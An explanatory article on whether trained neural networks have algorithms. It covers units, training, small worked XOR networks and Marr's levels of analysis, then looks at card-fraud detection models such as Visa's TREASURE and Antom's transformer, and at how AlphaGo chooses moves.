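# Do neural networks have algorithms? How deep networks detect card fraud and play Go

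## What is being asked when we ask whether a neural network has an algorithm?

An artificial neural network is software that turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. A separate procedure called training, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are close to the ones people want. The name comes from a simplified model of the nerve cell that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, although the networks now used for language no longer draw on the biology (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024).

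In the ordinary sense, an algorithm is a finite list of definite steps that leads from an input to an output, as in long division. Researchers disagree about whether a trained network has an algorithm, partly over facts and partly because people use the word for at least four different things when they talk about networks.

Suppose a bank screens card payments with a deep network. The network receives details of a payment, such as the amount, time and merchant, and returns a fraud score. The bank compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to approve, review or block the payment. If the bank blocks a payment, the customer may want to know what steps produced the score, but nobody at the bank wrote those steps down.

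AlphaGo raises the same difficulty. DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. It combines trained networks that rate moves and positions with a hand-written search through possible continuations. Its programmers can explain the search line by line, but they did not write the rules by which the networks rate a move.

### Units, layers and the forward pass

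The building block of a network is the unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the total through a simple non-linear function f. The result is the unit's activation:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training adjusts the bias along with the other numbers, so people usually count it among the weights.

In *NN Review*, a set of university lecture slides, Whitney (2026) works through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the products are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and adding the bias gives a total of 0.87. The unit then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, giving an activation of 0.70. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), is a simpler function and perhaps the most common choice. It leaves a positive total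 unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, so the same unit would have an activation of 0.87.

Units are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the raw input, the second works on the activations of the first, and so on up to the output layer. The layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is deep. Without the non-linear function, many layers could compute no more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. For example, 2(3x + 1) + 4 = 6x + 6.

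Running a network on one input means doing this arithmetic once, from front to back, which is called the forward pass. In a plain network of this kind, the arithmetic has the same form for every input, with the same multiplications in the same order and weights that stay fixed once training has ended. None of it refers to fraud or Go. It can also be very long, since large networks in 2022 already had on the order of a hundred billion trained numbers, according to the textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*.

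### How training sets the weights

People usually train networks by gradient descent. They start from random weights and choose a loss function, which measures how far an output lies from the right answer. *Lecture 21*, from a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the quantity that training tries to lower, the average loss over n examples:

R = (1/n) · Σ loss(yᵢ, network(xᵢ))

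Here xᵢ is an example input and yᵢ is the right answer for it. Since the examples do not change, R depends only on the weights. The training program uses calculus to find how fast R changes as each weight increases. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers R and repeats both steps, often a great many times.

A network with a single weight, y = w·x, is enough to show one training step. Suppose the only example has input 2 and correct answer 6, the loss is the squared error, and w starts at 1. The output is 2, so the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2·(2 − 6)·2 = −16, so raising w will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2, and the loss drops to 0.64. In a deep network, the chain rule of calculus extends this computation back through the layers to find the slope for every weight.

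*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of a widely used textbook, explains that the training data specify what the output layer must do for each example, but not what the earlier layers must do. The learning algorithm determines how those layers are used.

### A network small enough to read

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It has two hidden units and one output:

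h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2·h₂

There are only four possible inputs, so one can run them all by hand.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on. Logicians call this "exclusive or", or XOR. Textbooks often use it (it is the first worked example in *Deep Feedforward Networks*) because a linear classifier cannot represent it, as Grosse notes in *Multilayer Perceptrons*. To see why, suppose a single unit computed XOR by outputting 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b was above 0. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so b is at most 0. It must output 1 when either input is on alone, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both above 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b, which is at least 0. The unit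 therefore wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on, so the network needs its hidden layer to compute XOR.

We can tell what that work is from the weights. The activation h₁ is the number of inputs that are on, and h₂ is the amount by which that number exceeds one. The output is h₁ − 2h₂, so the network counts the inputs that are on and cancels the count if both are. Knowing this, we can also predict what a change to the network would do. If we replace the −2 with −1, the output when both inputs are on becomes one instead of zero, so the network now computes "at least one of the two is on".

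Someone chose these weights to be easy to read. If we multiply both weights leading into h₁ by 7.3 and divide the weight leading out of it by 7.3, every output stays the same. But h₁ now holds 7.3 times the count, and someone seeing the weights for the first time would take slightly longer to understand them. Both versions have the same loss, so a low loss doesn't indicate that the weights will be easy to read.

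### One function, many algorithms

In mathematics, a function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs. The table above would fully define a function even without its two middle columns. Those columns belong to the algorithm, which is a finite list of definite steps on intermediate results that computes the function.

Sorting shows that very different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, selection sort and merge sort can both put the list Mara, Ben, Zoe, Ali in alphabetical order. Selection sort searches the whole list for the earliest name, sets it down first, and repeats the process with the remaining names. It sets down Ali, Ben, Mara and Zoe in turn, making 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 comparisons. Merge sort splits the list in half and sorts each half, which gives Ben, Mara and Ali, Zoe. It then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing the two names at the front and taking the earlier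 one. This takes 5 comparisons in total. For a thousand names, selection sort needs 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than 9,000.

The two methods return the same answer for every list, so telling them apart takes more than inputs and outputs. One way is to stop them partway. After two rounds, selection sort has put the first two names in their final places. Just before its last merge, merge sort has two sorted halves, with possibly no name in its final place.

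Networks allow the same freedom. Here is another one for XOR:

g₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

g₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = g₁ + g₂

This network also outputs 0, 1, 1, 0 on the four inputs, but it never computes a count. It compares the two inputs and outputs 1 if either is larger than the other. When both inputs are on, its hidden activations are 0 and 0, while those of the counting network above are 2 and 1. When only one input is on, its hidden activations also show which one, information that the counting network loses at its first step.

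If the four rows of the table were the whole training set, both networks would have an average loss of zero, and the training data would give no reason to choose between them. But when both inputs are 0.5, which is outside the training set, the counting network returns 1 and the comparing network returns 0. The networks therefore share a function only on the four inputs in the table, whereas the two sorting methods agree on every input. The difference in method matters in practice when someone uses a network on inputs unlike the ones it was trained on.

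### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr gave the best-known version of the distinction between what a system computes and how it does so. He illustrated it in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, a chapter of his 1982 book, by describing a supermarket cash register in three ways.

The top level covers what the register does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, two piles of goods should cost the same whether paid for separately or together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions are enough to define addition.

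The middle level describes how the computation is done. It consists of a representation for the numbers and an algorithm that works on it, such as Arabic numerals and the school rule of adding the last digits first and carrying. The choice of algorithm depends partly on the representation, since a rule that is easy in Arabic numerals may be awkward in Roman ones. The bottom level is the physical device that carries out the algorithm. A cash register built from transistors and a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm, and Marr mentioned a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction toy, that ran a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

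Marr called the top level "computational", which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes as a rather confusing label for a goal such as "sort a list of names". The number of levels need not be three. Marr and Poggio had counted four in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* divides the bottom level into three. All these schemes separate the input-output mapping from the steps that produce it, which is the only distinction needed here.

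Marr advised studying the middle level of a system we did not build by looking at its mistakes, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Poggio rejected their first algorithm for depth perception as an account of the brain, mainly because of evidence about what people see, but they kept their theory of what the visual system was computing.

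*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to neural networks. It argues for using the top level because people define the training objective themselves and so understand it well. But the function a network was trained towards can differ from the function its weights compute, as an example the paper takes from McCoy and colleagues shows. When researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. "It counts letters" is therefore a poor description even at the top level, and it is hard to think of a counting method a person would write that fails in this pattern.

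At the middle level, Ku and colleagues observe that language models acquire their algorithms through training, unlike older systems built from explicit rules, whose algorithms were defined in advance. These learned algorithms have no obvious location in the network.

### Four things that people call "the algorithm"

Someone who asks a bank for the algorithm behind its fraud scores could get four different answers, all of them honest.

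An engineer might describe the training procedure, which exists as code and data: gradient descent, the loss function, and past payments labeled as fraudulent or not. This explains how the weights got their values, but not what they do with a payment, because different methods can fit the same data and loss, as the two XOR networks illustrate.

She might describe the forward pass, which also exists as code, usually rather short. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, observes that a trained network and a program written by hand differ little in how they execute. Both are long sequences of instructions that a machine carries out on some data, and a patient person could follow either of them one instruction at a time. Petricek does find other differences, starting with the fact that people train a network instead of writing it. They can study an ordinary program's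 code or ask its author about it, but it is unclear what understanding a deep network would even mean. They can also check that a network passes its numbers along correctly, but proving anything about what it does is tricky.

A third answer would be the program around the network. At the bank, this is the code that collects the payment details, compares the score with the threshold and blocks the card. In AlphaGo, it includes the tree search, which is itself a substantial algorithm. People wrote these parts and can read them.

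The last of the four is the learned procedure, which is whatever steps the trained weights carry out between the input and the output, whether or not anyone can state them. For the little network above, it is "count the inputs that are on, and if both are, cancel the count". Nobody wrote the procedure in advance for a fraud network or for the networks in AlphaGo. The other three are already known and documented, so a careful argument about whether a network has an algorithm is about the learned procedure.

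One may object that the learned procedure is written down too. The forward pass, with the actual weights filled in, is a finite list of definite steps that computes exactly the function the network computes. By the definition given earlier, that is an algorithm, so in this sense every network trivially has one. People who want more than this want a description like the one in terms of counting, where the intermediate results stand for something and a person can see why the steps lead to the answer. Such a description might be true of a network or only a convenient way of interpreting the arithmetic. Which it is depends on what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm, and philosophers have competing theories of that.

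Researchers still disagree about this, sometimes sharply. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, hold that calling neural networks black boxes is inappropriate at best and malicious at worst. They argue that people designed and built these systems, and so know their structure, their purpose, and the function they are trained to approximate. Many engineered systems, including pendulums and databases, behave in ways that experts cannot predict, but Guest and colleagues do not think this makes them mysterious. They suspect that much of the talk of mystery serves to sell AI.

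The essay *do we understand how neural networks* accepts most of those facts but reaches a different conclusion. The essayist can write down the equation for gradient descent and knows what problem the training was meant to solve, but has almost no idea what solution ended up in the weights, and adds that in some cases there may be no such thing as understanding it. The facts Guest and colleagues list belong to the top and bottom of Marr's levels, while the essayist lacks an account of the middle one. They may disagree more about what counts as understanding than about networks.

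A research field has meanwhile grown up around the middle level. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations in order to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. They cite a comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled program. But a compiled program began as readable code that somebody wrote, and anyone who adopts the definition is betting that a trained network has something comparable to recover.

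That bet covers three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the learned procedure has any description beyond the raw arithmetic, whether researchers can find that description and show that it is the right one, and whether it would be short enough for a person to follow. The answer to all three is yes for the counting network, but that network has only nine numbers, including biases, and two of them are zero.

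## How does a deep network flag a fraudulent card payment?

A bank's fraud system combines a deep network with rules and checks that people wrote. The network is the only part that nobody can read line by line. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a $1,000 phone online at three in the morning. Several programs, and perhaps a person, handle the payment before the bank is done with it.

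### From the terminal to the investigator

*Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, divides a typical system into five layers. The first is the terminal, which runs conventional security checks, such as whether the card is active, whether the balance covers the purchase and, for chip cards, whether the PIN is correct. A thief with a working card number may well pass these checks.

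Blocking rules, which investigators write as if-then statements, come next. The chapter's example is a rule that refuses any internet payment on an unsecured website. The rules have to run within milliseconds, so they use only the details of the payment itself. Investigators aim for rules that almost never refuse a genuine payment. The phone shop's website is secure, so the payment gets through.

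The system then adds context from the card's history, known as aggregated features, such as the average amount spent, the number of payments that day and the location of earlier purchases. Two layers use these features. One consists of scoring rules, which are again if-then statements, with scores chosen by the investigators who write them. One example in the chapter gives a score of 0.95 to a payment made within an hour of another payment on a different continent. The other layer is the data-driven model, which estimates the probability of fraud using weights that a training procedure fitted to past payments. If the bank uses a deep network, it serves as this model.

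In the chapter's account, the bank authorizes the payment before these two layers produce a score, so it responds to a high score by blocking the card to prevent further fraud. Other systems compute the score before deciding whether to authorize the payment. In either case, an alarm may go to an investigator, who calls the cardholder and labels the payment genuine or fraudulent. The bank then retrains the model on these labels.

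| Part of the system | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Terminal checks | Programmers wrote them |
| Blocking rules | Investigators wrote them |
| Aggregated features | Analysts chose them and programmers wrote the code |
| Scoring rules | Investigators wrote them and picked the scores |
| Data-driven model | People chose its design and data; training set its weights |
| Threshold | The bank chose it |
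| Final label | An investigator decides, often after a phone call |

Only the data-driven model contains a learned procedure.

### Rare fraud and the choice of a threshold

The model gives each payment a score, and the bank sets the threshold at which it acts. Suppose that 1,700 out of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and that at the bank's threshold the model flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the genuine ones. It then raises 1,360 correct alarms and about 4,990 false ones, so only about 21% of its alarms are correct. Most alarms are false because there are so many more genuine payments than fraudulent ones.

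Accuracy, the share of all payments that a model classifies correctly, is a poor measure of how well it detects fraud. This model makes about 5,330 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.47%. A program that never flagged anything would make only 1,700 mistakes and reach 99.83%. *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues, 2021) gives the same warning for a fraud rate of 3%, at which a program that flags nothing is 97% accurate. It points to measures that ignore the genuine payments a model correctly lets through. The main ones are precision, the share of alarms that are right (21% here), and recall, the share of frauds that raise an alarm (80%).

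A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. If raising the threshold cut recall to 60% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the model would raise 1,020 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. About half of its alarms would be right, but it would miss 680 frauds instead of 340.

Which threshold is better depends on what the mistakes cost. If the score is a true probability p, a missed fraud costs L and a false alarm costs c, then flagging a payment pays off when p·L is greater than (1 − p)·c, which means

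p > c / (c + L)

If a false alarm costs $10, the bank should act on any score above about 0.01 for the $1,000 phone, but only on a score above 0.33 for a $20 purchase. A single threshold for all payments ignores this difference, and Nesvijevskaia and colleagues observe that machine-learning methods rarely take it into account. In practice, investigators may have time to check only a few alerts a day, in which case the bank gives them the payments with the highest scores, up to the number they can check.

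Fraud's rarity also causes trouble in training, because genuine payments make up nearly all of the average loss. One remedy is to train on every fraud but only a sample of the genuine payments. If the bank kept one genuine payment in 100, frauds would make up about 15% of the examples instead of 0.17%. The network's scores would then overstate the chance of fraud unless someone corrected them, so a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of fraud.

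### Thirty years of neural fraud scoring

Banks used neural networks to detect card fraud long before people spoke of deep learning. In 1993, American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reported on Mellon Bank, whose old system flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day. Staff investigated up to 1,000 flagged transactions a day and found about one fraud a week. After the bank installed a neural network from the company Nestor, staff found four frauds a day among about 400 flagged accounts. By the bank's figures, this was a large improvement, but there were still about 99 false alarms for every fraud found.

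Doug Reilly of Nestor told the newspaper that one could see a traditional statistical model as a neural network with a single cell. This is true of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that is exactly one unit with a sigmoid function. Reilly and Ghosh published a technical paper on neural fraud scoring in 1994.

HNC, Nestor's main competitor, released its Falcon system in September 1992, according to a press release that Strickland forwarded to a mailing list (*Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud*, 1993). Falcon compared each payment with the cardholder's purchase patterns and with recent trends in fraud. American Banker described two models in the system, one built on fraud data from all of HNC's clients and the other on the individual cardholder's account. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes Falcon as a neural network that works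 in real time, with a companion tool that attaches reasons to its scores.

Models of this kind depend on people to decide which facts about a card's past are worth computing. So do gradient-boosted trees, a popular alternative that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Recurrent networks reduced this dependence. A recurrent network processes a card's payments in order and carries a list of activations, the hidden state, from each payment to the next:

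new state = f(current payment, previous state)

The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) describes the hidden state as a summary of the earlier purchases. Training determines what the summary includes, whereas an analyst had to choose an average or a count. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) recounts that Wiese and Omlin applied an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to card fraud in 2009 and argued that it suits cards with histories of different lengths. The same paper mentions a 2018 result in which an LSTM was only slightly better than a random forest, another method based on decision trees, for face-to-face payments.

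Branco, Almeida and colleagues (2020), in *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection*, dropped the aggregated features altogether. They reported better detection than leading models with less computation, though most of them worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection. A system like theirs learns another of the parts that the table above lists as written.

### How TREASURE represents a payment

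The newest fraud models use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Visa's researchers trained on about six billion transactions from 30 million cardholders.

The researchers first sort the transactions by card and time. They then separate static attributes, which stay the same throughout a card's history, from dynamic ones, which can change with every payment. The issuing bank and card type are static, for example, while the merchant and amount are dynamic. The model uses five static and sixteen dynamic attributes, most of which Visa keeps secret.

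Payment amounts enter the network as logarithms. Most payments are small and a few are very large, so on the ordinary scale the large ones would obscure the differences among the rest. In base-10 logarithms, $10, $100 and $1,000 become 1, 2 and 3, so each tenfold increase adds 1. The time between payments also enters as a logarithm.

Merchants are harder to turn into numbers. The software can give every merchant or country an index, but the size of the index means nothing. In the paper's example, Tanzania has index 57 and the United States has index 58. The network therefore uses the index only to look up a row in a table. The row is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the merchant or country in all later calculations. The network learns these numbers during training, along with its other weights, and merchants that play similar roles in people's spending tend to end up with similar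 rows.

Yeh and colleagues checked this by plotting 500 merchants on a flat map, using a linear projection of their embeddings. Merchants from the same country clustered together, and so did the countries of continental Europe. In a second map, drug stores were close to grocery stores, and fast-food places were close to restaurants. Nobody had specified these groupings by hand. The maps make the embeddings partly readable, but they don't show how the later layers use them.

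A few more layers combine the embeddings with the logged amounts and times, giving one list of activations for each payment.

### Attention over the card's history

At this point each list describes only one payment. A $1,000 phone purchase is hard to judge without knowing what else was bought with the card, so the transformer adds information about those other purchases through an operation called attention.

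For every payment, the network uses trained weights to compute three new lists of numbers, which people call the query, the key and the value. To update payment i, it takes the query of i and the key of each payment j, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. The result is a match score, sᵢⱼ. It then converts the match scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to average the values:

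shareᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

update for i = Σⱼ shareᵢⱼ · valueⱼ

Standard transformers also divide the match scores by a constant, which keeps them from growing too large.

Suppose the card was previously used to buy $10 of groceries and a $100 pair of headphones. Let the phone's match scores be 0 with the groceries, 2 with the headphones and 1 with itself. The shares are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If each value is the base-10 logarithm of the amount (1, 2 and 3), the average is 2.15. This mostly reflects the price of the headphones, the earlier purchase most like a phone. A later unit could subtract 2.15 from 3 to measure how far the new payment exceeds similar earlier ones. In a trained network, though, queries, keys and values are long lists of numbers that need not correspond to anything a person would name.

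In the plain networks described earlier, only fixed weights multiply the activations. Attention also multiplies them by the shares, which the network computes afresh for every card. The weights that produce the queries, keys and values stay fixed. The forward pass is therefore still a known list of arithmetic steps, but how much one payment affects another depends on the input.

TREASURE lets each payment draw only on itself and earlier ones by setting the shares of later payments to zero. The static attributes come first in the sequence so that every payment can draw on them. The network applies attention in three layers, each with four separate sets of queries, keys and values. The researchers limit the history to 512 transactions, which covers more than two years for most cardholders.

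### How the network scores abnormal behavior

The neural network uses its activations for payment i to predict the attributes of the next payment, including its merchant and amount. It also uses them to predict signals that the payment network attaches to payment i itself, such as an approval or refusal code. Visa knows these signals only after processing payment i, so they can't be inputs for that payment.

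For an attribute with a few possible values, the network computes a number for each value and turns these numbers into probabilities, with the same formula that produces the shares in attention. The loss is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave the correct value. Some attributes have over 100 million values, and doing this for every merchant would take too much memory, so in training Yeh and colleagues compare the correct merchant with a random sample of 1,024 others. For amounts, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation on the log scale.

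The most important output for detecting fraud is a flag that marks whether a payment is abnormal for the cardholder. The network is a classifier that learns to predict this flag from past examples, and the predicted probability can serve as a score. An abnormal payment, such as the first purchase on a honeymoon, is not necessarily fraudulent.

The network predicts many things, so the researchers had to decide how much each should count. They left the flag's loss unchanged and scaled down any larger loss to match it. For example, if the flag's loss was 0.2 and the loss for predicting the next merchant was 5, they multiplied the merchant's loss by 0.04 to bring it down to 0.2. They then averaged the other losses and added the average to the flag's loss, so the other predictions together could never count for more than the flag.

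This human choice had a large effect on what the network learned. Yeh and colleagues measured its detection of abnormal behavior as a ratio to that of Visa's existing system, so a ratio of 1 means equal performance.

| Version of the model | Ratio to Visa's deployed system |
|---|---|
| TREASURE | 2.12 |
| Same network, all losses simply added up | 1.88 |
| Same network, all losses given equal influence | 0.18 |
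| Trained on the abnormal flag alone | 1.96 |
| LSTM in place of attention | 1.44 |

The researchers describe the first figure as a gain of 111% over the deployed system. Visa has not disclosed the measure or said how the old system works, so the figure doesn't mean that the model catches 111% more fraud. The test also ran on stored data, and the company was still working towards full deployment. The comparisons between versions are more informative, since they share a measure and a baseline. The version trained on the flag alone already reached 1.96, so predicting the next payment and the other signals accounts for only a small part of the gain. Replacing attention with an LSTM reduced the gain by much more.

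### A test on live payments

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Ant International, a payments company whose Antom brand serves merchants. The model has about 7 billion weights, uses about 1.7 billion of them for any one task, and combines three kinds of input. Transformers process the separate histories of the user, the card and the device. Another part handles a table of features, including hand-designed statistics and the current payment's details. A third part represents relations between users, based on their account profiles and their connections to one another.

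When a payment comes in, the system gathers these inputs, runs the model and passes the score to a separate program, which combines it with written rules and makes the decision. This all has to happen within 250 milliseconds. The model takes about 47 milliseconds on average. To save time, the company computes the information about relations in advance and looks it up when a payment arrives.

From June to October 2026, the company randomly divided live payments among this model and two older ones. Each model could intervene on 0.5% of its payments, and that limit determined the threshold. The overall loss rate is the money lost to disputed payments, after recoveries, as a share of successful payments. The new model's rate was 37.88% lower than that of XGB-Online, a set of gradient-boosted trees that the company regularly refits, and 24.07% lower than that of the other older model, which applies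 attention to a table of features.

During the first eight weeks, all three models scored payments without intervening, so the researchers could compare how much fraud each would have caught. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored highest included 29.79% of those that turned out to be bad, compared with 7.39% for XGB-Online and 16.52% for the other model. If only that 0.5% had been flagged, the new model would still have missed about 70% of the bad payments.

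This is better evidence than Visa's, because the company assigned payments at random and measured actual losses. But the researchers stopped counting losses on October 25, eleven days after the test ended, and cardholders often dispute payments later than that. The early cutoff affected all three models, so it may not have changed the comparison much. A bigger limitation is that both results come from the companies that built the models, and these companies don't share their data or many of the technical details.

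The same goes for most claims about such models. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's new model improved card-fraud detection by "up to" 85.5% over the bank's own specialized models. Mastercard has announced a model trained on billions of transactions, but the evidence for its performance is internal, according to Business 2 Community's *Mastercard Says Its New AI Model Will Target Payments Insights, Not Chatbots* (2026). Companies train these models in different ways. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes PRAGMA, a model from the bank Revolut that learns by filling in hidden parts of 24 billion banking events instead of predicting the next one.

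Han and colleagues also tested their model with some inputs removed, using average precision, which summarizes precision over all possible thresholds. The full model scored 3.89%, compared with 1.06% without the histories and 2.49% without the table. The table contains hand-made features, which Branco and colleagues had managed without, but it also holds the current payment's details. The test did not separate the two, so it doesn't show whether the hand-made features themselves helped.

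### Why nobody writes the learned part as a list of rules

Investigators already write scoring rules, but writing down the rest of what the model does is difficult, partly because most signs of fraud are weak. With 1,700 frauds in a million payments, the odds that a payment is fraudulent are about 1 to 587. Suppose a purchase at night is three times as common among frauds as among genuine payments. A night purchase then has odds of 3 to 587, or about a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent, so a rule that blocked every night purchase would be wrong about 199 times out of 200. But if a payment shows six such signs, and they are independent of each other, the original odds are multiplied by 3⁶ = 729, which gives about a 55% chance of fraud.

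A short rule such as "count the signs" could handle signs that are merely weak, but it works less well when the meaning of one sign depends on others. Han and colleagues describe a buyer who changes cards after a rejection but keeps the same device and internet address. After a second rejection, the buyer changes both card and device, and the third attempt succeeds two minutes after the first. Changing cards is ordinary, and so is sharing an internet address with family, but they are suspicious in combination with the rejections and the timing at a single merchant. If there are 30 yes-or-no signs and any of them can change the meaning of any other, there are more than a billion combinations to consider.

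An investigator who had seen this case could write a rule for it. Han and colleagues found the pattern by inspecting a group of 374 histories with similar activations in the trained network, most of which involved attempts to evade controls. But such a rule would describe one pattern that people recognized in the group, not the steps the network uses to score those payments or what it does with payments outside the group. The Fraud Detection Handbook says the data-driven model is expected to find frauds using rules that go beyond investigators' experience and may not be interpretable.

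The rules' goal is also hard to define exactly, because the labels are late and incomplete. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues point out that some frauds come to light only much later and others never do, so the training data contain frauds labelled "genuine". Investigators mostly check payments that raised an alarm, so past models and rules affect which frauds the next model can learn from. Training therefore pushes the network towards predicting which payments people will label as fraudulent, which differs somewhat from predicting which payments are fraudulent.

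Training a network to predict a card's next payment partly avoids this problem, because every payment except the latest is followed by another, which no investigator has to label. Antom's model similarly learns from histories without fraud labels before it learns from labeled cases. For two groups of merchants, Han and colleagues found that a model trained this way did better with a quarter of the fraud labels than a model that skipped the first step did with all of them.

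Finally, fraudsters change their methods once the old ones stop working, so the bank trains the model on newer payments. This changes the model's weights and may change how it combines the signs. Even a perfect list of the rules the model had learned by last year could then be wrong about the current model, and someone would have to work it out again.

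## How did AlphaGo choose its moves?

AlphaGo relies far more on code written by programmers than a bank's fraud system does. Before playing each move, it explores thousands of possible continuations of the game, using its neural networks to decide which ones to try and to rate the results.

### Stones, liberties and ladders

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a 19 × 19 grid cross. Stones of the same color that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A lone stone away from the edge has four liberties, so capturing it takes four enemy stones.

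An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. Some eyes are false and don't protect the group. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo, gives the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for groups that form a loop, which Go programs also tend to misjudge.

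A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps reducing an enemy group to a single liberty and the other keeps extending the group to get back to two. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until the fleeing group either runs out of liberties at the edge or reaches a friendly stone, which usually saves it. The outcome of a ladder that starts near one corner may therefore depend on a stone near the opposite corner.

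At the end of the game, players get one point for each place on the board that they occupy or surround. White also gets a bonus for moving second, typically 7.5 points, and the higher total wins.

### Why no program can search the whole game

There is a short algorithm that would play Go perfectly. Score every finished game as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, then work backwards, giving each earlier position the value of its best move:

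v(position) = max over moves of −v(position after the move)

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

Nobody can run this algorithm on a full board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's paper describing AlphaGo, estimates that a Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. That makes about 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences, compared with about 10¹²³ for chess. Storing a value for every position isn't feasible either, because there are about 10¹⁷⁰ of them (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). Wu believes that the largest board anyone has rigorously solved is 5 × 5, or possibly 5 × 6.

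A program can save work by stopping before the end of the game to estimate who is winning, and by skipping moves that look unpromising. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions with a formula that people had written. Many researchers thought that a good estimate for Go was out of reach. AlphaGo uses trained networks for both tasks. A value network estimates who will win from a position, and a policy network gives each legal move a probability.

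### What the policy network receives

The policy network takes a position as 48 grids of 19 × 19 numbers, called planes. Three mark which points hold the player's own stones, the opponent's stones, or nothing. Eight more record how recently each stone was played.

Most of the other input planes hold facts that ordinary code computes from the board before the network runs. Eight planes show liberties. The first marks stones whose group has one liberty, the second marks those with two, and so on up to eight or more. Other planes show how many stones a move would capture or lose. Two planes mark moves that would succeed in capturing or escaping through a ladder, which the program identifies by playing the ladder to its end with a hand-written search. So when the network rates a move in a ladder, it uses the result of that search.

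The network processes these planes by convolution. Each convolutional unit takes its inputs from a small square of the board, and the network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every point. Suppose a 3 × 3 filter works on the plane that marks empty points, with a weight of 1 for each of the four direct neighbors of the central point and 0 everywhere else. Its output at each point is the number of empty neighbors, which for a lone stone is its number of liberties. This isn't enough for a larger group, because some of its liberties may be next to stones further away. Later layers would have to pass the information along the group.

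Training sets the weights of AlphaGo's filters. Each filter in the first layer combines values from all the input planes, and each filter in a later layer combines activations from all the filters in the layer before it. In the match version, the first layer has 192 filters covering 5 × 5 points, and each of the next eleven layers has 192 filters covering 3 × 3. Each of these twelve layers is followed by a ReLU. A thirteenth layer reduces the 192 activations at each point to one number, and the network turns these numbers into move probabilities with the same formula that produces the shares in attention. The network has about 3.9 million weights in total, which is tiny by today's standards.

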